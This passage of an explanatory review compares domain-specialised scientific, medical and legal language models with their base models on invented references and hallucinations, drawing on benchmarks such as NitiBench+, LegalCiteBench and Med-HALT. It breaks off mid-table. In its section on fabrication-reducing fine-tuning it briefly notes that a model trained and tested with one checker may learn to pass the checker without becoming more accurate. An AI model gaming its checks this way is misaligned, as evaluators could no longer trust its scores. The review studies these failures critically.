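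Some of the scientific models also returned empty reference lists more often than the general models did. S1-Base-32B gave no references for 304 of the 2,500 prompts, compared with three for Qwen3-32B, and SciLitLLM1.5-7B gave none for 230, compared with one for its base model. An empty list contains no real references, so it presumably scores zero, as a list of five invented references would, but it is much safer for a doctor or a lawyer. A specialist model could therefore score worse on this measure and still give users fewer invented references.

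### How large and how reliable the differences are

With 2,500 prompts per model, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so Abu Ahmad and colleagues also report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. When they compared all the general models as a group with all the scientific ones, d was 0.22 for citations and 0.13 to 0.15 for the two measures of factual support. Within pairs, the effect on citations ranged from 0.14 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.51 for Qwen3-32B.

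Factual support varied by model family. The claim support score fell in all four Qwen pairs (d between 0.24 and 0.30), fell slightly for OpenScholar and hardly changed for either SciTulu model. A second measure, which checks claims against Google results, was available for three pairs. It was higher for OpenScholar than for its base model, lower for SciLitLLM1.5-7B and almost unchanged for SciTulu-70B.

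The kind of training may explain part of this variation. SciLitLLM and S1-Base had continued pretraining on scientific text followed by supervised fine-tuning, whereas SciTulu and OpenScholar had only fine-tuning. The larger losses in factual support all occurred in models that had continued pretraining. This is consistent with forgetting, which Abu Ahmad and colleagues list among several possible causes. But the comparison covers only four model families, and both of those with continued pretraining started from Qwen models, so the pattern could just as well be due to Qwen. SciLitLLM's fine-tuning data also included about three million general instructions, so even a matched comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scientific text.

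The measures of factual support have a more basic weakness. The researchers asked two people in each field, all with at least a bachelor's degree in it, to judge 958 claims from two of the models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges agreed with each other only modestly (0.30), and the survey-article check barely agreed with them (0.05). The Google check did better (0.27), but the judges had seen the same search results it used, which probably raised its score. Those results were not always authoritative. In the arts and humanities, the software drew on Facebook more often than any other site.

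The citation check is more trustworthy. Its verdicts matched a person's on about 90% of 115 references, although it accepted eight that do not exist. The study's best evidence is therefore the consistent fall in citation scores, although these scores reflect brevity as well as invention. The evidence that adaptation makes a model's ordinary scientific claims less accurate is weaker.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that scientific models sound more assertive than general ones but are less confident internally. They measured assertiveness with software that rates the certainty of wording from 1 to 6, and internal confidence by the probability a model gave to the words it produced. Across all models, the median certainty rating was 4.84 for general models and 4.87 for scientific ones. The typical probability per word fragment was about 88% for general models and 86% for scientific ones.

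The differences are small, and the combination appears in only two of the seven pairs, S1-Base-8B and SciTulu-7B. Internal confidence fell in the four scientific models with seven or eight billion parameters but rose in the three larger ones. Both SciLitLLM models used slightly less assertive wording than their bases. A buyer shouldn't assume that a specialist model will use confident wording when its internal confidence is low, although some models may do so. The researchers caution that neither measure is an established test of overclaiming.

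### Medical models and their base models

Medicine has more matched comparisons, but most measure accuracy. Jeong and colleagues tested ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 22 sets of questions. Eight sets used clinical notes, with tasks such as working out what an abbreviation meant or whether a patient had diabetes. The rest tested medical knowledge, mostly through exam questions.

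They first looked at how developers had tested their own claims about nine families of medical models, including two that handle images. Six of the original papers compared the medical model with its base model. Two made some allowance for the choice of prompt, and none tested whether the improvement was statistically significant.

Each omission can create an apparent gain. A prompt that suits the medical model can work poorly for its base model, so Jeong and colleagues chose prompts for each model separately, using questions excluded from the final test.

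Chance matters because some of the tests are short. PubMedQA, a standard test, has 1,000 expert-labelled questions, which Jeong and colleagues split into two halves. On 500 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 75% will often score two points (ten questions) higher or lower by luck, and its 95% margin of error is almost four points. To allow for this, the researchers used a bootstrap, which redraws the test questions at random many times and recalculates the difference between the models each time. They counted a win for the medical model only if its advantage persisted across the redraws.

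Few of the medical models' gains remained. On questions about clinical notes, when each prompt included three worked examples, the medical models did significantly better than their base models in 26.7% of comparisons, significantly worse in 56.7%, and about the same in the rest. Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. The medical models then scored an average of only 1.6 percentage points higher on medical knowledge and had no consistent advantage on clinical notes.

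One possible reason is that the base models had already learned much of the material. Several of the medical models were trained further on PubMed articles, and developers of general models rarely disclose whether their training text included the same articles. Clinical notes are also full of abbreviations, jargon and grammatical errors, unlike published articles, so training on journals may do little to help a model read a discharge summary.

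These comparisons do not measure fabrication. In one of their two methods of collecting answers, Jeong and colleagues restricted the model to the letters of the answer choices, so it could neither invent a study nor abstain. The comparisons still give hospitals indirect evidence, because in most of them the extra training did not reliably improve the answers. That weakens the usual argument that a medical model should invent less because it knows more medicine.

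The results are also becoming dated. All ten models came from Llama 2, Llama 3 or an early Mistral model, and developers have since released much stronger base models. Newer matched comparisons are somewhat more favourable to medical models. The German medical models that Doll and colleagues trained improved in exam accuracy and in a judging model's ratings of factuality. MedGemma, a medical family that Google built on its general Gemma 3 models, does better than Gemma 3 on several medical tasks in Google's own tests. These gains are in accuracy or a judging model's ratings, though, and a model can become more accurate while still inventing a reference whenever it lacks one.

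### Recognising a false medical answer

Two benchmarks test whether medical training helps a model recognise hallucinations in answers it didn't generate. This is a different skill from avoiding hallucinations, but it matters because hospitals may want to use medical models to check answers, and a model that can't recognise false statements is unlikely to catch its own.

*MedHal* (2025) tests both Llama-3-8B and OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model built from it. The benchmark measures how well each model detects hallucinations using F1, which combines the share of hallucinations a model catches with the share of statements it flags that are in fact hallucinations. It then averages this with the F1 for true statements, giving a score of at most 1. The general model scored 0.70 and the medical model 0.41. After the researchers trained both to detect hallucinations, the general model rose to 0.90,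 but the medical model reached only 0.67, slightly below the general model's original score. The changes OpenBioLLM's developers made to Llama seem to have made it harder to train for this task, but it is difficult to say why because the developers have not disclosed their training data.

Pandit and colleagues compared general and medical models on 10,000 questions with false answers. When the prompt supplied relevant knowledge, general models could detect the false answers better than medical ones. Letting models reply "not sure" also made their verdicts more precise. False answers close in meaning to the true one were the hardest to detect, and a busy clinician is also most likely to miss them.

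### Comparisons that mix size, age and ancestry

Studies that rank medical models against unrelated general ones report much larger gaps. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), the share of answers labelled as hallucinations on four sets of medical questions was 20.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model. The rates for three medical models of similar size were at least twice as high:

| Medical model | Base model | Answers labelled as hallucinations |
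|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B (September 2023) | 44.6% |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 (July 2023) | 55.7% |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | Llama (February 2023) | 57.3% |

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the general model is newer than all three base models. Among the medical models, those built on newer base models also did better. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect this pattern if most of the gap came from the base models rather than the medical training. To test this, the researchers would have needed to ask the base models, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and the original Llama, the same questions.

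The best-known comparison of this kind, by Kim and colleagues, has the same problem. In the latest version, they tested seven general models and four medical ones. The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. MedGemma scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

An earlier version of the study used different models, so the newer figures do not apply to it. Its medical models were PMC-LLaMA, AlphaCare-13B and MedAlpaca-13B, all descended from Llama, and did not include MedGemma. Its general models included OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1.

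The earlier version describes the test, Med-HALT, in detail. Some tasks test reasoning by requiring a model to reject a wrong answer that the prompt presents as correct, notice that none of the listed options is right, or recognise that a medical question is nonsense. Others test memory, for example by giving a model the identification number of a PubMed article and asking for the title. These memory tasks resemble the problem of invented references. A model cannot work out the title from the number, so if it has not memorised the pair, it must either abstain or make something up.

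In that version, the scoring gave one point for a right answer and deducted a quarter point for a wrong one, so a model gains from guessing whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. This discourages wild guesses at titles, but it still rewards guessing on a multiple-choice question if the model can rule out even one or two options.

The models in the earlier version illustrate why the gap between the two groups can't simply be attributed to domain adaptation. The medical models were small and built on some of the first open models, whereas most of the general ones were leading commercial systems that were newer and almost certainly much larger. Companies had also put far more effort into training the commercial systems to reason and follow instructions. None of the medical models was built on any of the general models in that version.

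The study doesn't include the medical models' scores before medical training, so it can't show whether the training raised or lowered them. A model that scored 51% after training could have started at 40% or at 62%, for example, and would trail the general models by about 25 points either way.

Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from the reasoning ability and broad knowledge models gain in large-scale pretraining, not from optimising them for one domain. They have some good evidence for their claim about reasoning. Asking models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.6% to more than 97%. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations traced 64% to 72% of them to mistakes about causes or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge. Training on more medical text might not correct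 such mistakes.

The part about domain training goes further than the evidence. The researchers would need to show that medical training added little to a given base model, and their comparison doesn't show that. Some of the gap may also reflect how people used the models, since the earlier version found that older medical models benefited from prompts and search. The practical advice is better supported. A hospital choosing between an old, small medical model and a leading general one has good reason to prefer the general one, whatever caused the difference. A hospital that must run a small model on its own computers needs a matched comparison.

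Kim and colleagues also surveyed clinicians from September to December 2024. Of the 70 respondents in the latest version, 91.8% said they had encountered medical hallucinations, and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. Kim and colleagues had originally reported 75 participants, including researchers as well as healthcare professionals. The answers suggest that hallucinations were a familiar problem among people already using these tools, but the survey didn't measure how often hallucinations occurred per answer or whether specialist models caused more of them than general ones.

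### Models that read medical images

Medical image models can also fabricate by describing something that isn't in the picture. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, Cao and Peng (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions about CT scans, MRI scans, chest X-rays, heart tracings and pathology slides. A quarter of the questions were ordinary ones about the image. The rest were traps that paired a question with the wrong type of image, implicitly assumed something false, or openly suggested a false clinical claim.

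Earlier benchmarks used similar traps on fewer kinds of image. According to Cao and Peng, the 2024 benchmark MedVH drew its main diagnostic questions only from chest X-rays.

The results for six of the models, in percentages of questions answered correctly, were:

| Model | Type | Ordinary questions | False assumption | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Medical | 22.8 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
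| LLaVA-1.5-7B | General | 42.8 | 52.0 | 40.3 |
| MedGemma-4B | Medical | 51.2 | 2.4 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 64.8 | 74.8 | 64.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | Medical | 51.2 | 70.0 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | General | 55.6 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

Cao and Peng compare LLaVA-Med with LLaVA-1.5 and MedGemma-4B with Qwen3-VL-4B, and conclude that medical models perform worse than general ones of the same size. They suggest that fine-tuning may add medical knowledge while weakening a model's resistance to misleading questions. MedGemma-4B answered about half of the ordinary questions correctly but almost never detected a false assumption in a question. In a hospital, a model like that might describe a fracture because the doctor's question mentioned one.

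However, neither pair isolates the effect of medical training. MedGemma is built on Gemma 3, not Qwen. LLaVA-Med and LLaVA-1.5 are related, but Jeong and colleagues report that LLaVA-Med was built on an earlier version, LLaVA-v0, so it lacks the later improvements in LLaVA-1.5.

The rest of the table shows that model generation and size can also make a large difference. Among the general models, the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B beat Qwen2-VL-7B by 24 points, so a newer generation alone can account for a large gap. The two MedGemma models scored the same on ordinary questions, but the larger one detected 70% of the false assumptions and the smaller one 2.4%. If medical training had destroyed this ability, we would expect the larger model to have lost it too. The data fit two explanations: small models may be easier to mislead, or medical training may damage them more.

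The ranking at the top is also uncertain. Cao and Peng ranked the models on each of the 20 combinations of image type and question type and tested whether the average ranks differed. Qwen3-VL-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 72.9%, but its average rank was not significantly different from those of GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-4B or MedGemma-27B. With only 20 combinations, the test was rather insensitive and could have missed a real difference.

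Jeong and colleagues compared two medical image models, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo, with the general models they were built from, LLaVA-v0 and Open-Flamingo. Neither medical model consistently beat its base on eight sets of image questions, even after the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair for the task. This is better evidence about the effect of medical training than the gaps in the table, but it concerns older models and questions that weren't designed to mislead them. A matched version of Cao and Peng's test would be easy to run for MedGemma, because Google has released Gemma 3 in the same two sizes. Asking those models the same 1,000 questions would show whether medical training made the smaller MedGemma worse at resisting false assumptions or whether its base model was already poor at it.

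## Legal models compared with general ones

Fabrication is easier to count in law than in medicine. A country's statutes form a finite list, so software can check whether a cited section exists. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) applied such a check in *NitiBench+* to 33 models answering questions about Thai law. The models include five matched pairs, and two of the five adapted models are legal ones. Developers adapted the other three mainly for Thai or other Southeast Asian languages, so those pairs show what further training can do to a model but not what legal training does.

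### How the Thai test works

The questions come from decisions by three Thai courts. In one case, an insured woman died leaving no spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court rejected the claim because the section then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. A model reads the facts of a case like this and must give a verdict, its reasoning and the sections that apply.

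Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested every model on 500 cases in three settings. In the first, the model answers from memory and sees only the question and the date of the decision. In the second, it has a search tool that it can use any number of times, and each search returns the ten closest matches among the sections in force on that date. In the third, the prompt contains the sections that the court relied on, so the model only has to apply them. A law firm's assistant would usually work with a search tool.

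Three other language models grade each answer from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme, and the median grade is the answer's score. An answer with the wrong verdict can earn at most four points.

The check for invented law does not depend on these judges. Software looks up each cited section in a database of 106,041 sections from 5,912 laws, including old versions. It counts a citation as invented if either the law or the section is missing from the database. It skips citations it can't check against the database, such as those to ministerial regulations, so a model could invent a regulation without being caught. The result is a rate per citation, not per answer.

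A check that cited sections exist will also pass a real section that is irrelevant to the case or has since changed. The legislature later added siblings to the list of heirs, so an answer based on today's text would wrongly entitle the sister to the money. In a separate experiment with 13 open models, Akarajaradwong and colleagues supplied the correct sections in their current wording instead of the wording in force at the time. Where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, the average grade was 0.45 points lower, but the score for citing the right sections hardly changed. About half of the 156,650 Thai decisions they examined cite law that has since changed. A legal model trained on one year's statutes could therefore give outdated answers while citing only real sections.

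### What further training changed

In this table, each cell lists the base model first and the adapted model second.

| Pair | Invented citations, with search | Searches per case | Grade from memory | Grade with search | Grade with sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash, GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 1.1%, 0.0% | 10.3, 16.1 | 3.08, 2.91 | 4.80, 5.43 | 5.89, 6.48 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 6.7%, 19.4% | 2.9, 0.0 | 1.23, 1.18 | 1.45, 0.87 | 2.78, 1.92 |
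| Nemotron 3 Nano, SEA-LION v4.8 30B | 0.5%, 0.1% | 2.9, 4.7 | 1.15, 1.66 | 1.62, 2.45 | 2.71, 3.53 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, SEA-LION v4.8 120B | 0.0%, 1.0% | 6.5, 6.2 | 2.05, 2.04 | 3.23, 2.88 | 4.29, 4.29 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, OpenThai 2.0 27B | 0.1%, 0.0% | 17.6, 16.6 | 3.18, 2.96 | 5.48, 5.10 | 6.04, 5.85 |

GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal is a legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash, both from the Chinese company Z.ai. When answering from memory, the legal model invented 11.1% of the sections it cited, compared with 14.9% for its base. This reduction of about a quarter is based on a single answer per case and has no published margin of error. The legal model's grade from memory was slightly lower than its base's, so greater knowledge of Thai law does not explain the reduction. The legal model may have learned to stick to familiar laws, although the study did not test this.

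The legal model did better than its base once it had access to the law. It searched more often and cited on average 73% of the sections the court relied on, compared with 58% for its base. Its grade was 0.63 points higher than the base's with search, and 0.59 points higher when the sections were already in the prompt. Because the two gains are so close, most of the improvement probably came from applying the law better, and less from the extra searches. At list prices, a case cost 17 cents with the legal model and about 4 cents with its base.

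OpenThai 2.0 Legal, a model trained on Thai legal text, shows the opposite effect. With a search tool available, its base, a model from NVIDIA, searched about three times per case, while the legal model never searched. The legal model's grade was 0.58 points lower than the base's, and it invented 19.4% of its citations, compared with 6.7% for the base. A law firm that swapped the legal model into software built around the base could lose the benefit of retrieval without noticing, because the answers would still contain citations.

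The lost searches are only part of the problem, because OpenThai 2.0 Legal scored 0.86 points below its base even when it was given the court's sections. The training therefore also seems to have made it worse at using supplied text. All the models ran with default settings and the same prompt, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues note that a model tuned for another style of prompt might do better.

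OpenThai 2.0 Legal probably invents a smaller share of its citations than its base model when neither has documents, and a larger share when both have a search tool. The legal model never searched, so its 19.4% fabrication rate is in effect a rate from memory. Its base invented 53.0% of its citations when answering from memory, so a test from memory alone would have suggested that the legal training reduced fabrication. The comparison is rough because the prompts in the two settings differ.

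The three pairs without legal training also gave mixed results. When answering from memory, SEA-LION v4.8 30B invented 24.4% of its citations, compared with 44.3% for its base. It also searched more when it could. The larger SEA-LION model searched about as often as its base and did worse with search. Four other models in the study share a Thai base model with eight billion parameters, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues could not test because it can't answer questions in a chat format. Two of them, THaLLE and OpenThaiGPT, never searched, yet one invented 11.3% of its citations and the other 23.8%. The rate of invented citations can therefore differ twofold between models from the same base, depending on how their developers finish the training.

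### The strongest general models

General models differ from one another far more than GLM 5.3 Flash differs from its legal version. Answering from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none of them. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. With the search tool, the fabrication rate rounded to 0.0% for all 13 commercial models, including Z.ai's legal one.

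These models also recalled much more Thai law. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 points without the court's sections, more than the legal version of GLM scored with them. As in medicine, comparing unrelated models can't show the effect of specialist training. But a firm that can use a leading commercial model has little reason to choose a small legal one in the hope of fewer invented statutes.

A model that cites only real sections may still not cite the right ones. When Claude Fable 5.1 could search, it found 88% of the sections the court relied on, but only 39% of the sections it cited were among them. Many of the others may be related law that the court did not need, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that citing extra sections lowered a model's grade only slightly. A lawyer would still have to read them to find out which matter.

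### Recalling American cases from memory

American lawyers rely heavily on earlier court decisions, which they cite by volume, reporter and page, as in 466 U.S. 668. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested whether 21 models could recall such citations without access to documents or search. It used almost 24,000 test items drawn from 1,000 recent American court opinions.

In the retrieval task, a model gets a short question, written as a lawyer would ask it, and must list the cases to cite. One question concerns a passenger in New Jersey whose car the police searched without a warrant. The reference answer is the list of cases cited in the opinion that the researchers based the question on. In the completion task, the model gets a few of those cases and must supply the rest. The score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of the model's citations that are on the list with the share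 of the list that the model cited.

No model reached 7 on either task. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 on retrieval and 6.35 on completion. SaulLM-54B, the only legal model in the test, scored 3.77 and 4.06. It beat most general models on retrieval, but Chen and colleagues did not test its base model, Mixtral, so the result can't show whether legal training helped. The most closely related model in the test, the much smaller Mistral-7B, scored 2.85 and 2.56.

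The scores are low partly because the task is nearly impossible. A New Jersey lawyer could answer the question about the passenger by citing many cases that this opinion never mentions. The researchers acknowledge this and call the lists a conservative reference, not the only acceptable answers. They also limited answers to 400 tokens, which may have cut some of the models' lists short. All 21 models are older than the strongest ones in the Thai test, and current models may recall American cases much better.

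SaulLM-54B scored 75.59 out of 100, the highest of any model, on a test of spotting errors in a paragraph with one citation, which the researchers had sometimes altered. Legal training may have done better here than medical training, since OpenBioLLM was worse than its base at detecting false statements, but the scoring makes this hard to judge. A model that approves every citation gets 100 points for each correct one and 20 for each altered one, and a model that objects to every citation without correcting any gets 40 for each. Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48, barely better than always objecting would. SaulLM-54B clearly behaved differently, but without separate scores for correct and altered citations, we can't tell how much of its lead came from recognising errors and how much from approving more citations.

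### What the Misleading Answer Rate measures

Chen and colleagues also report a Misleading Answer Rate, which pools retrieval, completion and a third task in which the model must identify a case from anonymised facts:

Misleading Answer Rate = low-scoring answers that name a case or citation / all low-scoring answers

A low-scoring answer is one with 40 points or fewer. The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models, including 97.69% for SaulLM-54B. The exception was GPT-5 mini, at 89.24%.

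The measure shows how rarely a model abstains when it can't produce the expected answer, not how often it makes up a case. Suppose an opinion cites 15 cases and a model lists three of them. All three citations are correct, but the model has recalled only a fifth of the 15 cases, so it scores 33 and its answer counts as misleading. A list of real and relevant cases that the opinion did not cite would score zero and also count as misleading.

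Human reviewers sorted a sample of the unmatched citations into four groups: nonexistent or unverifiable cases, references with mistakes, real but irrelevant cases, and real cases that might be relevant. Chen and colleagues do not report the proportion in each group, which would have come close to a fabrication rate. The models' instructions were also to list the relevant cases directly, which discourages abstention.

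The researchers then tested whether a better instruction would help. They told three general models not to guess when unsure of a citation, and to say they could not verify it. Each model answered 9,798 retrieval and completion questions with and without this instruction.

| Model | Misleading Answer Rate, original prompt | With the instruction | Abstained with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
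| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 62.7% | 37.3% |

The instruction made two of the three models abstain much more often, but citation scores stayed close to zero for all three. An instruction can't add a citation that a model's weights don't hold. It also didn't help the models separate what they knew from what they didn't, because they knew almost none of the expected citations. For Llama, answers that missed the expected cases fell from about 100 to 63 per hundred questions asked, but nearly all the answers it gave still missed them.

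That improvement is worthwhile because it would save a lawyer from looking up 37 useless lists, but it is much smaller than the one in Şenol's prompting experiment, where the models knew most of the answers. Chen and colleagues did not give the instruction to SaulLM-54B, so their experiment can't show whether legal training makes a model more or less likely to abstain. They also used a different judge model, which is why the first column of the table doesn't match the rates in the main test.

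### When the database is incomplete

A check against a database can also wrongly flag real law as invented. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how large this error can be. Four commercial models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law, and software checked each statute article they cited against a database of citations taken from court decisions. At first the database held about 467,000 citations, and 15% to 21% of the models' citations appeared to be invented. Ten weeks later, a rebuilt version held 331 million, and the rate for the same answers fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

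The smaller database was missing large parts of the law, so the check rejected real citations. One answer about customs violations cited six consecutive articles of the Customs Code, all real, and the check rejected every one. An earlier version of the paper had reported the high rate as real, which was plausible partly because it was close to the rate Magesh and colleagues had found for commercial legal research tools.

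The cause is that a database built from court decisions contains only the articles that those decisions happen to cite. If it includes a random fraction p of all citations, an article that courts have cited k times appears in it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The smaller database held about one citation for every 710 in the larger one. At that rate, an article cited 500 times in the larger database has roughly an even chance of appearing in the smaller one, and an article cited 100 times has about a 13% chance. When Ovcharov simulated smaller databases by drawing random citations from the larger one, the scores came within 0.018 of the originals on a scale from 0 to 1. The change in scores did not come from the models' answers.

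Ovcharov then used a separate register of legislation to check which database was right. The smaller database had flagged 54 citations in a fifth system's answers, and all 54 were to real articles. The larger database flagged only four citations across all the systems. Two were clearly invented, including one to Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. Another was to a real article that no decision in the database had cited. The last could have been to an invented article or a repealed one, and the register did not show which.

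This kind of error could distort a matched comparison as well as a single rate. If legal training leads a model to cite more obscure provisions, an incomplete database will flag more of its citations than of its base model's, even if all of them are real. This problem is less likely to affect the Thai results, because Akarajaradwong and colleagues built their database from the statutes and excluded citations that the database could neither confirm nor rule out. The strongest models' near-zero rates also suggest that few real sections are missing, since gaps would have produced false alarms for them too.

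With only 100 questions, Ovcharov could not reliably tell any two of the four models apart, whichever database was used. A buyer who compares a legal model with its base model on a small set of questions may have the same problem, especially if both rarely invent anything.

### How far the results carry to other law

The kind of citation affects how often a model's ignorance leads to fabrication. Ukraine's Civil Code ends at Article 1308, so a model that picks a number at random within that range will usually name a real article, even if it is irrelevant to the question. A guess at the volume and page of an American case is much less likely to match the first page of a real opinion. The Thai results fit this pattern. Of the 19,815 invented citations across all 33 models, 82% named a law that does not exist, and only 18% gave a real law a section it doesn't have. A model that knows equally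 little about both would probably fabricate more often when citing American cases than when citing statutes. Cases are also harder to check, and Ovcharov expects database gaps to matter more for them, though the study did not test this.

A model can also know one jurisdiction's law well and another's poorly. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available general models which article of a data protection law covers a given subject. They named the right article 94% to 100% of the time for the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, but only 6.5% to 40% of the time for the Saudi equivalent. Asking about the Saudi law in Arabic rather than English made little difference. One of the three, Nemotron 3 Super, is the base of the larger SEA-LION model in the Thai test. It was right every time about the European law but only 13% of the time about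 the Saudi law.

Most of the wrong Saudi answers named real articles, often close to the right one. Alrajeh calls these answers fabrications, but by the strict definition they are ordinary errors. A lawyer may find them harder to spot than citations of articles that don't exist. The models rated their confidence at 0.8 or higher for 91% of these answers, so the ratings gave no useful warning.

None of the three is a legal model, so the study can't show whether training on Saudi law would close the gap. Training has more room to help where the base model has learned little. But unfamiliar facts also caused the most forgetting in the controlled experiments, so training on little-known statutes might bring both larger gains and larger losses than training on well-known European law.

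Akarajaradwong and colleagues do not say which country's law Z.ai used to train the legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash. If it was mostly Chinese law, there is no particular reason to expect the model to have learned Thai sections, though it might have improved at answering questions about Chinese statutes from memory. OpenThai 2.0 Legal is better evidence on whether training can add knowledge of Thai law, because its developers did train it on Thai legal text, and its grade when answering from memory did not improve.

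Chinese criminal judgments could provide more matched pairs. In *JuDGE*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked general and legal models to draft complete judgments from the facts of real cases. Both kinds drafted poorly when used directly, and fine-tuning and retrieval improved the results. The benchmark scores whether the cited statutes match those in the real judgment, so an invented article and a real but irrelevant one count as the same mistake. Looking up the models' citations in the benchmark's collection of 55,348 statutory articles would distinguish these mistakes if the collection is complete enough. Each legal model would also need to be compared with its own base model.

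## Fine-tuning designed to reduce fabrication

Developers trained most of the specialist models described so far to know more about a field or answer its questions better. Some researchers instead train a model to make fewer false statements, and their experiments are the strongest evidence that further training can reduce fabrication. A lower error rate can still be misleading, because the model may have improved only on questions like those in its training, or it may just say less. If the researchers used the same checker in training and testing, the model may also have learned to pass the checker without becoming more accurate.

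### Teaching a model to quote statutes

Hu and colleagues trained two small general models, GLM4-Chat-9B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B, to quote Chinese statutes accurately when answering legal questions. To create training answers that contained real law, they first had GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, answer questions from a public legal dataset. Because GPT-4-turbo also invents statutes, software extracted each statute it cited and searched a database of real statutes for the closest match. GPT-4-turbo then used the matches to revise its answers. This produced 12,149 examples. For the 3,883 examples about individual provisions, they gave GPT-4-turbo a real provision and had it write a question that the provision would answer, then answer that question with the provision's text supplied. Three lawyers reviewed 100 examples and rated fewer than 4% as low quality.

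The researchers fine-tuned each model on these answers and then ran three rounds of preference training. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model answers the training questions.
2. Software checks the statutes it quotes and measures how closely each answer resembles the target answer.
3. Questions that the model now answers well drop out of the training set.
4. For the remaining questions, the model trains on pairs in which the target answer is the better one and its own attempt is the worse one.

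Direct preference optimization only trains a model to favor one answer over another, which may not be enough to teach it the exact wording of a statute. The researchers therefore added a term to the training objective that makes the model more likely to write the target answer word for word.

The models answered the 1,988 questions in LegalHalBench, which come from a law firm's consultations and from criminal judgments. The main measure is the share of quoted statutes whose name, article number and text all match a real statute. GPT-4-turbo also rated each answer from 0 to 10 on how well the law supported its advice.

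| Model | Quoted statutes fully correct | Truthfulness of advice |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-Chat-9B, before training | 6.5% | 8.52 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 26.9% | 8.77 |
| after three preference rounds | 38.4% | 9.08 |
| Qwen2-Instruct-7B, before training | 7.5% | 8.57 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 24.2% | 8.59 |
| after three preference rounds | 27.4% | 9.18 |
| wisdomInterrogatory (older legal model) | 18.1% | 8.50 |
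| LexiLaw (older legal model) | 17.6% | 8.49 |
| GPT-4o (large general model) | 16.0% | 9.30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (large general model) | 5.0% | 8.74 |

Training raised GLM4's score almost sixfold, and the small tuned model outscored much larger general models. But even in this best result, more than six in ten quoted statutes contained an error, so a lawyer would still have to look up every one.

The remaining 61.6% is not a fabrication rate, because a statute also fails if the model gives the right article but misquotes its text, which is an ordinary error. The extraction instructions also exclude statutes that a model names without quoting, so an invented article number without text could go uncounted. Because the score is a share of the statutes quoted, it doesn't show whether the tuned models quoted more or fewer statutes.

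Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement: 20 of GLM4's 32 points and 17 of Qwen2's 20. The preference rounds helped GLM4 considerably but Qwen2 only a little, and Qwen2 scored slightly better (28.5%) with a simpler form of preference training.

The same statute check selected the training cases and scored the test. This would be more worrying if the check relied on a model's opinion, but the software compares each quotation with real law. Its results also matched the majority view of three lawyers on 98 of 100 answers. However, the training targeted exact quotation, and the advice improved much less than the quotations did. GPT-4o gave the most truthful advice but quoted only 16% of statutes correctly.

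There is little evidence from outside the training task. On LawBench, a separate legal benchmark, the tuned GLM4 answered 63.0% of case-analysis questions correctly, up from 54.4%, but that benchmark doesn't count invented statutes. Hu and colleagues also compared their models with untuned ones that used retrieval, but they measured only how closely the answers resembled reference answers, so the comparison can't show which approach prevents more invented law.

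### Training only on what the model can recall

Hu and colleagues taught their models unfamiliar law. The experiments on new facts suggest a more cautious approach of removing facts the model doesn't know from the training answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) call this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning in *Stick to What You Know*. They used general questions and answers rather than medical or legal ones, so their results are about fine-tuning in general.

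The main method, Recall Rewrite, first splits each training answer into single claims. For each factual claim, GPT-5-mini writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that agrees with it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. In 3,468 training examples for Qwen3-4B, about 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

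The researchers tested the tuned models by asking them for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 subjects in areas such as finance and geography. They also tested an earlier method that removes claims the base model assigns a low probability. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Test and training method | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
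|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: ordinary fine-tuning | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Biographies: low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
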